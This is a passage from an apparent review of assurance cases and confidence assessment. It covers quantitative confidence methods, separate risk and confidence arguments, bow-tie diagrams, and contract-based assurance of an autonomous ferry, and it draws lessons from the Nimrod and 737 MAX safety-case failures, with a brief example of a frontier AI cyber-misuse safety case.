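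The same operations apply to the ferry's stopping argument, with the side claim as the link. Suppose that the missing 5% in each subclaim and in the link is ignorance, and that a false premise would mean a false conclusion. The result is about (0.87, 0, 0.13). If the 5% in each subclaim is instead evidence that the subclaim is false, the result is about (0.81, 0.14, 0.04). The belief in the second result matches the product rule. The belief in the first is higher because the calculation gives unknown claims an even chance of being true. A city might order more trials after the first result and look for faults in the ferry after the second.

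Herd and colleagues acknowledge two open problems. Several operations assume that pieces of evidence are independent, but safety measurements for AI often share a dataset or a model. The method also requires many opinions, and people need a structured way to form them.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a more basic objection to putting disbelief into the calculation. A sister ship's log with frequent misses would add some disbelief to the ferry's case, which strong evidence elsewhere could then outweigh. Under Assurance 2.0, the log is a defeater, and reviewers have to resolve it before they calculate anything. Resolving defeaters first is safer for a final decision to launch, but subjective logic is useful for tracking what engineers don't know while they are still collecting evidence.

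### Examples that break the methods

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of these techniques. Most used Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory. Like subjective logic, Dempster–Shafer theory can leave some belief uncommitted. Graydon and Holloway changed a few numbers in the inventors' published examples and often got implausible results.

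Average confidence across an argument's subclaims can be high even when one subclaim is very weak. If confidence is 99% in 19 subclaims and 10% in one, the simple average is still about 95%. If the weak subclaim is that a ferry's brakes work, the ferry is too dangerous to board despite the high average.

Average confidence also depends on how finely people divide an argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If someone splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new.

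A third argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. One method gave 89.5% confidence in safety when confidence in the completeness of the list was 85%. When Graydon and Holloway reduced that 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. By this calculation, the thoroughness of the search for hazards has little effect on confidence in safety.

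Bloomfield and Rushby have an answer to each, and the one on the hazard list is convincing. They treat the list's completeness as a side claim and multiply by the confidence in it, so confidence in safety falls from 76.5% to 0.009%.

One reply to the example of splitting one subclaim into ten is that it is contrived, because a small part of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. A better defence is that if the ten smaller subclaims share the weight of the original one, the average stays at 72.5%. The example is therefore a problem only for a method that gives every subclaim equal weight.

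They concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one low number among many, such as the one for the weak subclaim. They answer that the calculation would never take place, because reviewers would already have refused to accept that subclaim as true. This is reasonable for a subclaim at 10%, but it is less clear what reviewers would do at 80%. The protection therefore comes from the reviewers' judgement, not from the formula.

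More broadly, Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. Inventors usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of running a controlled experiment or checking the method against past projects. The 2025 method and the subjective-logic proposal also come with illustrative examples, so the criticism still applies to both.

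Many practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and one positively. Effort is another obstacle. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) models how effort grows with the size of an argument. It finds that a method called Certus takes less effort on average than Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory, although its worst case involves more complex decisions.

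### A safety case for cyber misuse

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied the two older rules to part of a safety case about misuse of an AI model for cyber attacks. The claim was that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. It had three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within one more day. The side claim was that these steps follow one another without delay.

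Each subclaim had its own evidence and side claim, which made seven numbers in total. Barrett and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration. Confidence in the three subclaims came out at 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, and confidence in the final side claim was 0.8:

$$0.48 \times 0.81 \times 0.56 \times 0.8 \approx 0.17$$

The seven doubts added up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero confidence. To reach 95% under either rule, all seven confidence estimates would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely hard to achieve for questions such as whether executives would really switch off a profitable model, and a complete safety case would contain many more estimates.

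They also tried to make such judgements easier to reproduce. They prompted 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts in 40 different roles, exchange estimates and revise them over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. They then used the panel to assess eight possible defeaters of the cyber safety case, and it gave seven of them a 62–73% chance of holding up. Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the procedure is reproducible, but the 50 copies may share the same errors because they are all the same model.

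Barrett and colleagues agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparing defeaters than as absolute levels of confidence. In the example, one defeater was that attacks sometimes go unnoticed for weeks, and another was that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting the first would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the second would raise it only to 0.20. Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely each defeater was to hold up and how much work it would take to investigate, and concluded that the developer should start with the first.

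Bloomfield and Rushby later applied their new method to the example. They classified the argument as cumulative, because each step depends on the one before, and got 21.8% for the three subclaims. Including the final side claim would bring this back to 17%. The new method gives a better reason for multiplying the numbers, but the result is no more reassuring.

It does address some of the other difficulties that Barrett and colleagues reported. They could not show that some subclaims matter more than others, and the partitioned formula has weights for this. They worried about subclaims that depend on the same staff and budget, and reviewers can now account for this with conditional probabilities or a Bayesian network. They also hoped that several independent lines of evidence could raise confidence, which the diverse formula allows.

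A second source of evidence may still add only modestly to confidence in the risk claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer could look for new attacks both in criminals' online forums and in security reports shared between companies. If each source alone justified Barrett and colleagues' figure of 0.6 for the detection evidence, and the doubts about the two sources were independent, together they would justify 0.84. Confidence in the seven-day claim would rise only from 0.17 to 0.24, because the other steps would still be weak.

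The new method also leaves people to supply the numbers at the bottom of the argument and decide how much confidence is enough. Another difficulty is that Assurance 2.0 allows a doubt to remain only if its risk is negligible. The developer therefore has to assess the risk that monitoring will miss a new type of attack, which means estimating the harm from an attack that nobody has yet imagined.

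## How have risk and confidence been joined in one structure?

The ferry's engineers have to explain to the city how they keep the risk to kayakers low, and why anyone should believe that they have. The strength of the brakes is part of the first explanation, and the competence of the people who tested them is part of the second. Engineers often write both into one long argument. Some have tried writing two linked arguments, attaching arguments to a diagram of the risk, or writing a contract for each part of the system.

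### Two linked arguments

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, describes how writers of a single argument tend to include anything that might bear on safety. The argument becomes long and rambling, and reviewers then struggle to notice when a necessary step is weak or missing.

Their alternative is the "assured safety argument", which has two parts. The safety argument explains how engineers have dealt with each hazard. Every claim in it must be about the system or its parts and concern the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. For the ferry, "the brakes stop a full ferry within 18 metres" belongs in the safety argument, with the brake test report as evidence, while "the testers loaded the ferry to its full weight" belongs in the confidence argument.

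Engineers link risk and confidence at assurance claim points, which they mark on a diagram of the safety argument. They can put a point on a piece of evidence, on background information such as the list of hazards, or on the step from subclaims to a claim. Each point leads to its own short confidence argument, which keeps side claims and their support out of the safety argument. Engineers review the quality of the risk assessment at the point on the hazard list.

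A confidence argument has to address assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence, such as the lack of trials at dusk. At each claim point, engineers give grounds for accepting the step, show that they have looked for deficits, and explain why the remaining ones are tolerable. They can argue that filling a gap would probably not reveal evidence against the claim, or that the rest of the safety argument hardly depends on that claim.

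Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument covers hazards such as dangerously low blood sugar, electric shock and infection, and it relies on a document that describes the pump's design. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the document. Nobody has reported such a fault, and tests of the finished pump would expose a wrong description anyway. Another is that patients might modify their pumps, which would make the document out of date. Nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

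A subtler gap is in how the safety argument classifies insulin doses. It divides them into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. These categories seem to cover every dose, but some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and the definitions may not make clear which category includes a dose ordered by an attacker.

Engineers can respond to a deficit by changing the design, the operation, the safety argument or the supporting evidence. To address the deficit at dusk, they could add a radar, keep the ferry in dock after four o'clock, argue from the record of a sister ship that sails in the evening, or run the missing trials. They can't remove every deficit, so Hawkins and colleagues want the effort spent on each one to reflect its risk. Experts carry out a small risk assessment of the argument itself, judging how likely the doubtful step is to be wrong and how much that would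 damage the argument. On the ferry, engineers would therefore fund the trials at dusk long before examining the word processor.

### Adding conformance

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, developed the idea further in *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021). The guidance covers security and other properties besides safety, so it calls Hawkins and colleagues' safety argument the "risk argument". It keeps the confidence argument and adds a third, the conformance argument, which gives reasons to believe that the system meets a standard or regulation.

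A conformance argument is organized by the requirements of the standard instead of by hazard. It contains no claims of its own about whether the risk is low enough. If the standard sets a risk target, the writer refers readers to the risk argument. If the standard prescribes certain techniques for an integrity level, the writer refers them to the confidence argument.

Suppose a harbour rule requires every ferry to keep a lookout. The operator of a crewless ferry would have to argue that cameras count as a lookout. Winning that argument wouldn't show that the cameras detect kayaks at 50 metres. If a single argument covered both points, the operator could easily present the first as if it settled the second. SCSC warns that developers can meet the letter of a standard but miss its intent, or use a standard outside the field it was written for. Both problems are likely with a new kind of ferry.

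Under the guidance, writers should give confidence arguments for the steps that matter most to the risk and for those that are unusual or hard to justify, but they need not do so for every step. They should also check whether several lines of argument share the same weakness, because examining each claim point separately would not reveal it.

SCSC later included assurance claim points in version 3 of its *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which governs Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing assurance arguments. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes similar points to connect arguments about daily operation with the risk argument from the design stage.

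### Arguments attached to a bow-tie

Aviation engineers have joined risk and assurance by starting from a picture of the risk called a bow-tie diagram. At its center is the "top event", the moment when people lose control of a hazard. Threats that could cause it are on the left and its consequences are on the right. Barriers along the connecting lines are meant to prevent the top event or limit the harm afterwards.

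The ferry's risk estimate already has this shape. The threat is a kayak in the ferry's path, and the first barrier is the detector. The top event is the ferry moving towards a kayak it has not detected, and the last barrier is the paddler, who may still get clear. Multiplying along this line gives the familiar estimate:

$$200 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = 0.002 \text{ collisions a year}$$

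Multiplying like this is valid only if the barriers fail independently, or if each figure already allows for the failure of the barrier before it. Suppose the engineers got the one-in-ten figure by watching paddlers in good light. If most of the kayaks the detector misses are in poor light, their paddlers may not see the ferry well either. If half of them fail to get clear, there will be 0.01 collisions a year, or one every 100 years.

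*Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Clothier, Denney and Pai, 2017) combines bow-ties with structured arguments. Its main example is a series of NASA trials in California's Central Valley, where small drones flew beyond their operators' sight near several small airports. The top event was a loss of safe separation between a drone and a crewed aircraft, and the consequence to avoid was a mid-air collision. Separation could be lost if a crewed aircraft strayed into the test area or a drone left it.

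Two of the barriers were surveillance, to spot an approaching aircraft, and avoidance manoeuvres, to move the drone out of its way. Clothier and colleagues wrote a four-strand argument that these barriers were independent, which included an analysis of common causes of failure and the use of different implementations and data. The bow-tie prompted the engineers to make this argument, which gave them a reason to trust the multiplication.

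They also propose arguing at five levels. The first covers all hazards, the second covers the risks from one hazard or one type of accident, and the third covers a single scenario. The fourth covers individual barriers, and the fifth covers the controls that make up each barrier, such as a radar. At the top level, reviewers ask whether the analysts have covered every hazard and consequence, while at the bottom they might ask how anyone would know if the radar stopped working.

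According to Clothier and colleagues, a full argument is more useful when numbers are hard to get, when a scenario depends on a single barrier, or when the independence of several barriers is in doubt. Where there is plenty of data on how often a barrier fails, the figures may be enough without one.

*Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* (Denney, Pai and Whiteside) combines many bow-ties into a "safety architecture" that covers a whole operation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) applies this to an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. The barriers include monitoring the system as it runs, switching away from a faulty controller or faulty perception, and emergency braking.

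Denney and Pai point out that if engineers use measurements only to check an argument, a measurement that contradicts a claim lets them see which conclusions have lost support, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. With a bow-tie, they can recalculate the risk. If the ferry's detector turns out to miss one kayak in 5,000, the claim about the detector is false and the expected number of collisions doubles to 0.004 a year. The city needs the new collision rate to decide whether to stop the service today or repair the detector next month.

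### Contracts between the parts

McGeorge and Glomsrud chose contracts after they and their colleagues tried a simpler approach, a single assurance case for the safe navigation of a real autonomous ferry, and failed. They used a software tool that let them assess every piece of evidence and every step, and trace confidence up to the main claim. But the argument needed too many claims with too many dependencies between them. Responsibility was also spread over several companies, which weren't necessarily willing to show each other all their details.

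So they divided the problem, using contract-based design, a method from software engineering. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud start with an analysis of the system. Engineers choose a level to begin at, such as the whole ferry or one component, and treat everything else as its surroundings. They identify what people need from it and write each need as a guarantee $G$. Then they list the assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about the surroundings that the guarantee depends on. Together these form an assurance contract:

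$$K = (\{A_1, \dots, A_n\},\ G)$$

A component satisfies the contract if its guarantee $G$ holds whenever all the assumptions hold. The contract doesn't cover cases where an assumption is false, so engineers also need refinements, which are links by which one component's guarantee or assumption satisfies an assumption of another.

The table gives their outline for the real ferry, with the source of each assumption in brackets where another part supplies it.

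| Part | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ferry | Keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles | Conditions in the surroundings |
| Motion planning and control | Takes over the ferry's guarantee, and sets the next target that keeps the ferry safe | A valid route and safe distance (deployer); data on obstacles and on the ferry (situational awareness); the ferry moves as ordered (dynamic positioning) |
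| Situational awareness | Supplies predicted data on obstacles, and data on the ferry itself | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour expected at this location |
| Dynamic positioning | Brings the ferry to the target position, speed and heading | A target to aim for (motion planning) |
| Deployer | Gives the ferry a valid route and safe distance | None listed |

Hazard analysis produced much of this table. Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, listed dangerous things the motion planner could do, such as giving no command or commanding the wrong speed, position or heading. They then looked for possible causes, such as the planner having the wrong route or poor data about obstacles, or the ferry not following its commands. For each cause outside the planner, the planner's contract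 included the assumption that it would not occur, and some other part or person had to guarantee that.

### Two questions about risk

If engineers knew for certain that every contract and refinement held, the guarantees would hold too and, according to McGeorge and Glomsrud, there would be no risk. In practice, people are unsure about all of them, and the risk comes from that uncertainty. Analysts can therefore examine one contract or refinement at a time.

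For a contract, they ask whether the guarantee could fail even though all the assumptions are true. For example, suppose the planner has perfect data and the ferry executes every command correctly. Two kayaks approach from opposite sides, and the planner speeds up the ferry to pass one, which traps it in front of the other. Better cameras wouldn't prevent this, because the fault is in the planner.

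For a refinement, they ask whether the guarantee could be true while the assumption it should satisfy is false. Suppose the situational awareness system guarantees a kayak's position to within 3 metres, but the planner's contract assumes 1 metre. Both components could satisfy their contracts and the ferry could still pass too close to the kayak. McGeorge and Glomsrud's short outline of the contracts leaves out accuracy, so nobody could find this fault from it. Glomsrud and colleagues give a fuller version, in which the data must meet an agreed minimum accuracy and the planner must allow for any remaining errors.

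The answers lead to safety requirements. The planner might have to keep a way to stop at all times. Closing the gap in accuracy requires either better sensors or a planner that keeps further from kayaks, and the companies that supply them may have to negotiate. Analysts can also change a contract, for example by adding the assumption that the ferry runs only in daylight, which someone else then has to guarantee.

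The assurance case follows the same divisions, with one module for each contract and one for each refinement. A contract module contains the argument that the guarantee follows from the assumptions. A refinement module contains the argument that one part's guarantee satisfies another part's assumption. Each module also shows that the engineers have met the safety requirements for that contract or refinement.

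Specialists can write and check these modules separately. On the real ferry, the dynamic positioning system was complicated but already had assurance and a good track record, so the engineers could leave its details alone and concentrate on the new navigation software. If the operator later replaces that positioning system, the planner's module can stay as it is, provided its assumptions haven't changed, and only the new component and its links need work.

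The method extends DNV-RP-0671, DNV's recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems. According to McGeorge and Glomsrud, the practice calls for an argument built from claims and evidence, uses a modular approach, and sets explicit requirements for the strength and objectivity of knowledge. They judge each module directly against such requirements instead of using integrity levels. DNV presents the practice as a way to go beyond legal compliance and as a practical guide to which EU AI Act rules apply and what evidence they require.

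### Where contracts are awkward

Formal proofs in contract theory show that if every contract and every refinement holds, the guarantee for the whole system follows. But the theory doesn't explain how a camera or a kayaker behaves, and it can't show that a list of assumptions is complete. McGeorge and Glomsrud accept that engineers need strong knowledge of the actual technology for that, which emerges only from assuring the whole system.

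SCSC's guidance describes properties that are hard to divide between modules. The imaginary ferry must react to a kayak within two seconds, so the engineers might allow the detector 0.8 seconds, the planner 0.7 and the thrusters 0.5. If the detector sometimes takes 0.9 seconds, it breaks its contract, even though the total may still never exceed two seconds because the other modules are fast at those moments. Testing the whole chain would better show whether the ferry reacts in time, but the engineers would have to give up some of the independence between modules.

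Components can also interfere with one another. If the detector and the planner share a computer, a heavy load on one can slow the other, and separate arguments about each will not cover this. SCSC suggests a higher-level argument about how the system shares resources. It also notes that an assurance case need not follow the system's architecture, since one argument about a common development process can serve many components. McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend following the architecture as a rule of thumb. That seems sensible for parts from different suppliers, but less so for several programs written by the same team.

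### A robotaxi in the emergency lane

McGeorge and Glomsrud also apply contracts above the level of a single vehicle. Their example, from Koopman and Widen, is the many incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. A risk assessment for one car would normally cover its passengers and nearby road users, so it could miss the harm to someone in a burning house a mile away when the car blocks a fire engine.

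To deal with this, analysts look at the city's emergency response, its traffic system and the car as three levels. The emergency service needs clear lanes, so the traffic system has to provide them. Each robotaxi must then guarantee that it will stay out of those lanes and that passengers and nearby people will be safe. Koopman and Widen want to define safety for such vehicles as meeting a set of constraints, one of which is sufficiently low risk. McGeorge and Glomsrud think this applies to any complex system.

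The two questions apply here too. A robotaxi could have a correct map of the emergency lanes and still break down in one, which would violate its contract. Or roadworks could force fire engines onto ordinary streets. Every robotaxi could still satisfy its contract by staying out of the marked lanes, but the refinement would be invalid because clear emergency lanes would no longer give the fire engines a clear route. No manufacturer could find that problem by studying its own car, so the city has to look for it.

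### Uncertainty in the model, confidence in the argument

The distance between a ferry and a kayak varies with wind, waves and sensor errors, so any guarantee about it has to allow for this uncertainty. McGeorge and Glomsrud, like Bloomfield and Rushby, keep this kind of uncertainty separate from confidence in the guarantee.

Their rule is to carry uncertainty about the system through models of the system, and to carry confidence through the argument. Suppose that errors in locating a kayak have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and errors in positioning the ferry have one of 0.8 metres. If the errors are independent, a simple system model combines them as

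$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.7 \text{ metres}$$

Three standard deviations would be 5.1 metres, slightly more than the 5 metres of clearance in the ferry's stopping distance. A strong wind might both shake the cameras and push the ferry off its position. If both errors grew together in the dangerous direction, the combined standard deviation would be 2.3 metres, and three standard deviations would be 6.9 metres. Engineers need to know how the ferry works to choose between these calculations, because the structure of the assurance argument doesn't show which one applies.

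The argument deals with other questions, such as whether the 1.5-metre figure came from trials that resemble real service. If those trials took place in daylight, the calculation may be correct but still deserve little confidence at dusk.

This separation prevents a mistake, but a decision-maker may still want to combine risk and confidence at the end. A 5% doubt about the ferry's argument was enough to push the estimated risk over the city's limit. McGeorge and Glomsrud don't supply such a figure because they see no objective way to assign one. They suggest three-valued logic as one way to trace confidence instead. City officials would learn that a guarantee is uncertain, but would have to work out for themselves how many collisions that could add.

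### Is a separate confidence argument necessary?

In McGeorge and Glomsrud's modules, each step has a stated justification. They hold that if people have good reason to trust the justification, the subclaims and the evidence, confidence in the conclusion follows automatically.

They do agree with Hawkins and colleagues that unnecessary detail makes assurance cases hard to follow, and that descriptions of working methods should be kept out of the main argument. A justification attached to a step also serves much the same purpose as a confidence argument attached to an assurance claim point.

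Keeping the justification beside the step it supports lets reviewers find the reason where they need it, and nobody has to update a second argument whenever the first one changes. A busy official is also less likely to read a tidy safety argument and never open the separate one that contains the doubts.

However, a justification can explain why a step is acceptable without recording what is unknown. An engineer might justify using the ferry's trials by explaining, truthfully, that they took place in the right harbour with the right boats, but not mention dusk. Under Hawkins and colleagues' scheme, the engineer would also have to list the deficits and explain why each is tolerable, which makes the omission harder to overlook.

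The word "automatically" is also too strong for a large system. Confidence in every step guarantees confidence in the conclusion only when that confidence is complete. Many small doubts can add up, and a single weakness can affect several modules. If the detector and planner teams both tested in the same harbour simulator, each could reasonably justify using it, but no one would notice the shared dependence without comparing the modules.

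It therefore makes sense to keep ordinary justifications next to the steps they support, and to keep one list of assurance deficits for the whole system. The list is especially useful with contracts, because the companies involved may never read each other's modules.

### Evidence that any of this helps

Hawkins and colleagues report that separating the arguments made them clearer and the core safety argument smaller, but they describe this experience as preliminary. McGeorge and Glomsrud say that, in their experience, contracts make cases simpler and their modules easier to reuse. Neither group offers a controlled comparison. For the real ferry, Glomsrud and colleagues were still researching how to use a contract to decide what to simulate, how to judge the results and how accurate the simulator must be.

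Some support comes from outside these groups' own experience. The proofs behind contract-based design show that the links between specifications can be made consistent, though they can't show that engineers will write good specifications. SCSC's guidance came from a consensus of authors, reviewers and assessors in industry and universities, so at least a wider group of practitioners finds the separation of arguments sensible. But the guidance is not fully independent support, because it builds directly on the original idea, to which Hawkins was a leading contributor.

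The NASA drone trials provide the most concrete result. Denney and Pai wrote a safety case that used bow-ties for the main risk assessments and structured arguments for the critical barriers, where the regulator wanted more assurance. The regulator evaluated the case and approved the flights. This shows that a regulator found the combination acceptable, though a different kind of safety case might also have won approval. The approval is not evidence for the five levels, which Clothier and colleagues developed from their experience with large safety cases, because this safety case did not use them.

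In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins himself argues that a better process will improve practice more than new notations and tools. His concerns include confirmation bias and safety cases that people write after the important decisions. Splitting an argument in two won't help much if people only start writing it the week before launch. Researchers could test whether the structure itself matters by planting the same errors in differently structured versions of one safety case and counting how many errors reviewers find in each.

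## Is the reasoning circular, and what happens when both sides share a mistake?

The ferry's assurance case uses the risk assessment as evidence that the remaining risk to kayakers is tolerable, but the risk assessment takes its miss rate from the assurance case. A sceptical official could object that if the two documents support each other, neither has to rest on outside evidence, so both could be wrong about the harbour and still agree.

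### When a loop is harmless

Two documents can cite each other without any claim supporting itself, so the official has to check individual claims. The engineers believe the miss rate is at most one in 10,000 because of trials with boats in the water. They calculate the collision rate from the miss rate, and judge from the collision rate that the risk is tolerable. This reasoning starts from the trials, so it isn't circular. It would become circular if someone defended the miss rate by citing the risk assessment's finding that the ferry is safe. A reviewer can detect circularity by striking out everything that depends on a claim and seeing what evidence for the claim is left.

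Repeating the cycle of risk assessment and assurance is normal engineering, as long as each round adds new evidence. Suppose the first risk assessment shows that failing to detect kayaks matters most, so the engineers run trials. A reviewer then asks about dusk, and further trials show that the ferry misses one kayak in 100 in that light. The engineers revise the risk estimate and keep the ferry in dock after four o'clock. This reasoning isn't circular, because the revised estimate uses trial results that weren't available for the first one.

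Reviewers can more easily count the same evidence twice without noticing. Suppose they think the miss rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10,000. The 30,000 trials without a miss favour the lower rate by about 19 to 1, which makes the reviewers 95% confident in it. They then read that the calculated collision risk is very low and treat this as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, although the analysts calculated it from the same trials. The reviewers' odds are now 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, so their doubt has fallen from 5% to 0.3% without any new trials.

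A shared assumption causes the same problem. If the risk analysts and the writers of the assurance case both assume that daylight trials resemble the whole service, their conclusions will match and seem to confirm each other.

### Where justification can stop

Even a chain of justification that isn't circular has to end somewhere. The engineers trust the trial result because someone watched the videos, and they trust the watcher because someone checked a sample of her work, and so on. Haugen describes two ways to stop this regress. Foundationalists continue until they reach propositions that need no further support. Coherentists accept a set of propositions that support one another, which critics say can lead to circular argument. Haugen recommends combining the two, so that the propositions fit together and the chain also ends in something self-justified.

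Very little about a harbour is self-evident, and Haugen accepts that people may disagree about whether they have reached a self-evident claim, or find that going further would cost too much. Engineers often stop at compliance with an international standard, but he thinks that may be too early for AI.

He also warns against judging a justification by whether it seems "very reasonable", because that judgment depends on what the assessor already believed. This warning applies to the Flage–Aven criteria, which use the same phrase to describe the assumptions behind strong knowledge.

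According to Haugen, how much uncertainty people will accept depends partly on the actual or perceived risk of being wrong. This is sensible, but it reintroduces a form of circularity. If a mistaken assumption makes the risk look small, people will stop checking early and may not check that assumption. Official inquiries have documented two cases in which something like this happened.

### The Nimrod safety case

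On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The design flaws involved dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

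The ministry had commissioned a safety case that should have caught this. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces how the fatal hazard, number H73, passed through three organisations:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the work.
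- The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully. It then graded the outstanding hazards itself and put H73 down as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting. It later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports.

The project team's leader later said that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable". Army Technology reported that he thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have led to further action.

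Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who start from that belief tend to rate a fire as improbable and see little point in checking the rating. The completed safety case then seems to confirm the belief they started with.

Thirty years of flying was evidence from outside the documents, but it was much weaker than it looked because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the air force had used the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. The record also contained warnings, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. According to FlightGlobal, a separate military inquiry found that the ministry had failed to fully recognise the danger of fuel leaks for around two decades.

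A shared belief was only part of the failure. Haddon-Cave also blamed budget cuts, constant reorganisation and BAE's deliberate failure to disclose how many hazards it had left open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE accepted responsibility for failings in its own procedures. Some reviewers never opened the reports, so better logic would not have helped them.

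### The 737 MAX and the pilot's response

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor gave a wrong reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight control software called MCAS, which used only one such sensor at a time, reacted by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Boeing's analysts had considered the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't, and classified it as "major" in normal flight, two grades below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the reasons in a 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, and found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it immediately with the ordinary controls.

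Boeing's simulator tests covered only an easier emergency. The testers moved the tail surface as MCAS would, without simulating the failed sensor behind it. Nobody had tested the assumption under the conditions of the accidents, where the same failure also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

Boeing also had evidence against it. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not shared this with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

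The severity classification set the standard of proof. Under American guidance, a "major" failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one should occur less than once in a billion hours and must not result from any single fault. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the wrong assumption about crews, together with an incomplete review of the accompanying warnings, had made it seem acceptable to rely on a single sensor. The assumption about pilots had therefore lowered the severity classification, which reduced the amount of proof required, including proof about pilots.

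The Indonesian investigators also noted that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines. Engineers normally stop asking for justification once an assumption matches accepted guidance, so a false one could easily go unnoticed.

One way to break this loop is to check each assumption as rigorously as the hazard would deserve if the assumption were false. The ferry's analysts assume that only one in ten missed paddlers fails to get clear. If none of them got clear, there would be a collision every 50 years instead of every 500. The city should therefore check this assumption as rigorously as it would check a ferry with ten times the risk.

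### Two arguments with one weakness

An obvious defence against a hidden mistake in one argument is to add a second, different argument. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) gives the example of a system that has passed its tests and undergone formal verification, a mathematical check of the software against its specification. Each is expected to raise confidence independently, so if one fails, the other still provides some support.

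*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) shows when this is true. It models an expert who wants to know whether some safety software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One "leg" of the argument is 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other is successful verification.

Verification depends on a correct specification, and testing depends on a correct test oracle, the method used to decide whether each test passed. Suppose the specification for the ferry's brake software gives the wrong weight for the ferry. Verification can then show that the software meets its specification even though it brakes too gently. If the testers judge each stop using the same wrong weight, the software will pass testing too.

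In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the expert's remaining doubt about the claim is 12% with verification alone, 12% with testing alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt, but simply multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%.

The numbers in this example are unusually favourable because the expert gives the oracle a 50% chance of being right overall, but a 71% chance if the specification is wrong. This makes the tests more trustworthy when the verification is worthless because it relied on a wrong specification. In practice, a wrong specification probably makes the oracle less likely to be right, as it does for the brakes. The table uses Littlewood and Wright's formula to show the effect of changing only this dependence.

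| Chance that the oracle is right if the specification is wrong | Doubt with both legs |
|---|---|
| 71% (the original example) | 4.5% |
| 50% (no connection) | 6.9% |
| 29% | 9.1% |

In the last row, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt. In a more extreme example of theirs, the expert has a 20% doubt about the specification, and verification against a correct specification never makes a mistake. The final doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong in that case.

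Additional favorable evidence can even reduce confidence. In a third example, the expert begins 80% confident in the claim. Successful verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%. Adding the verification to the tests therefore increases the doubt nearly ninetyfold.

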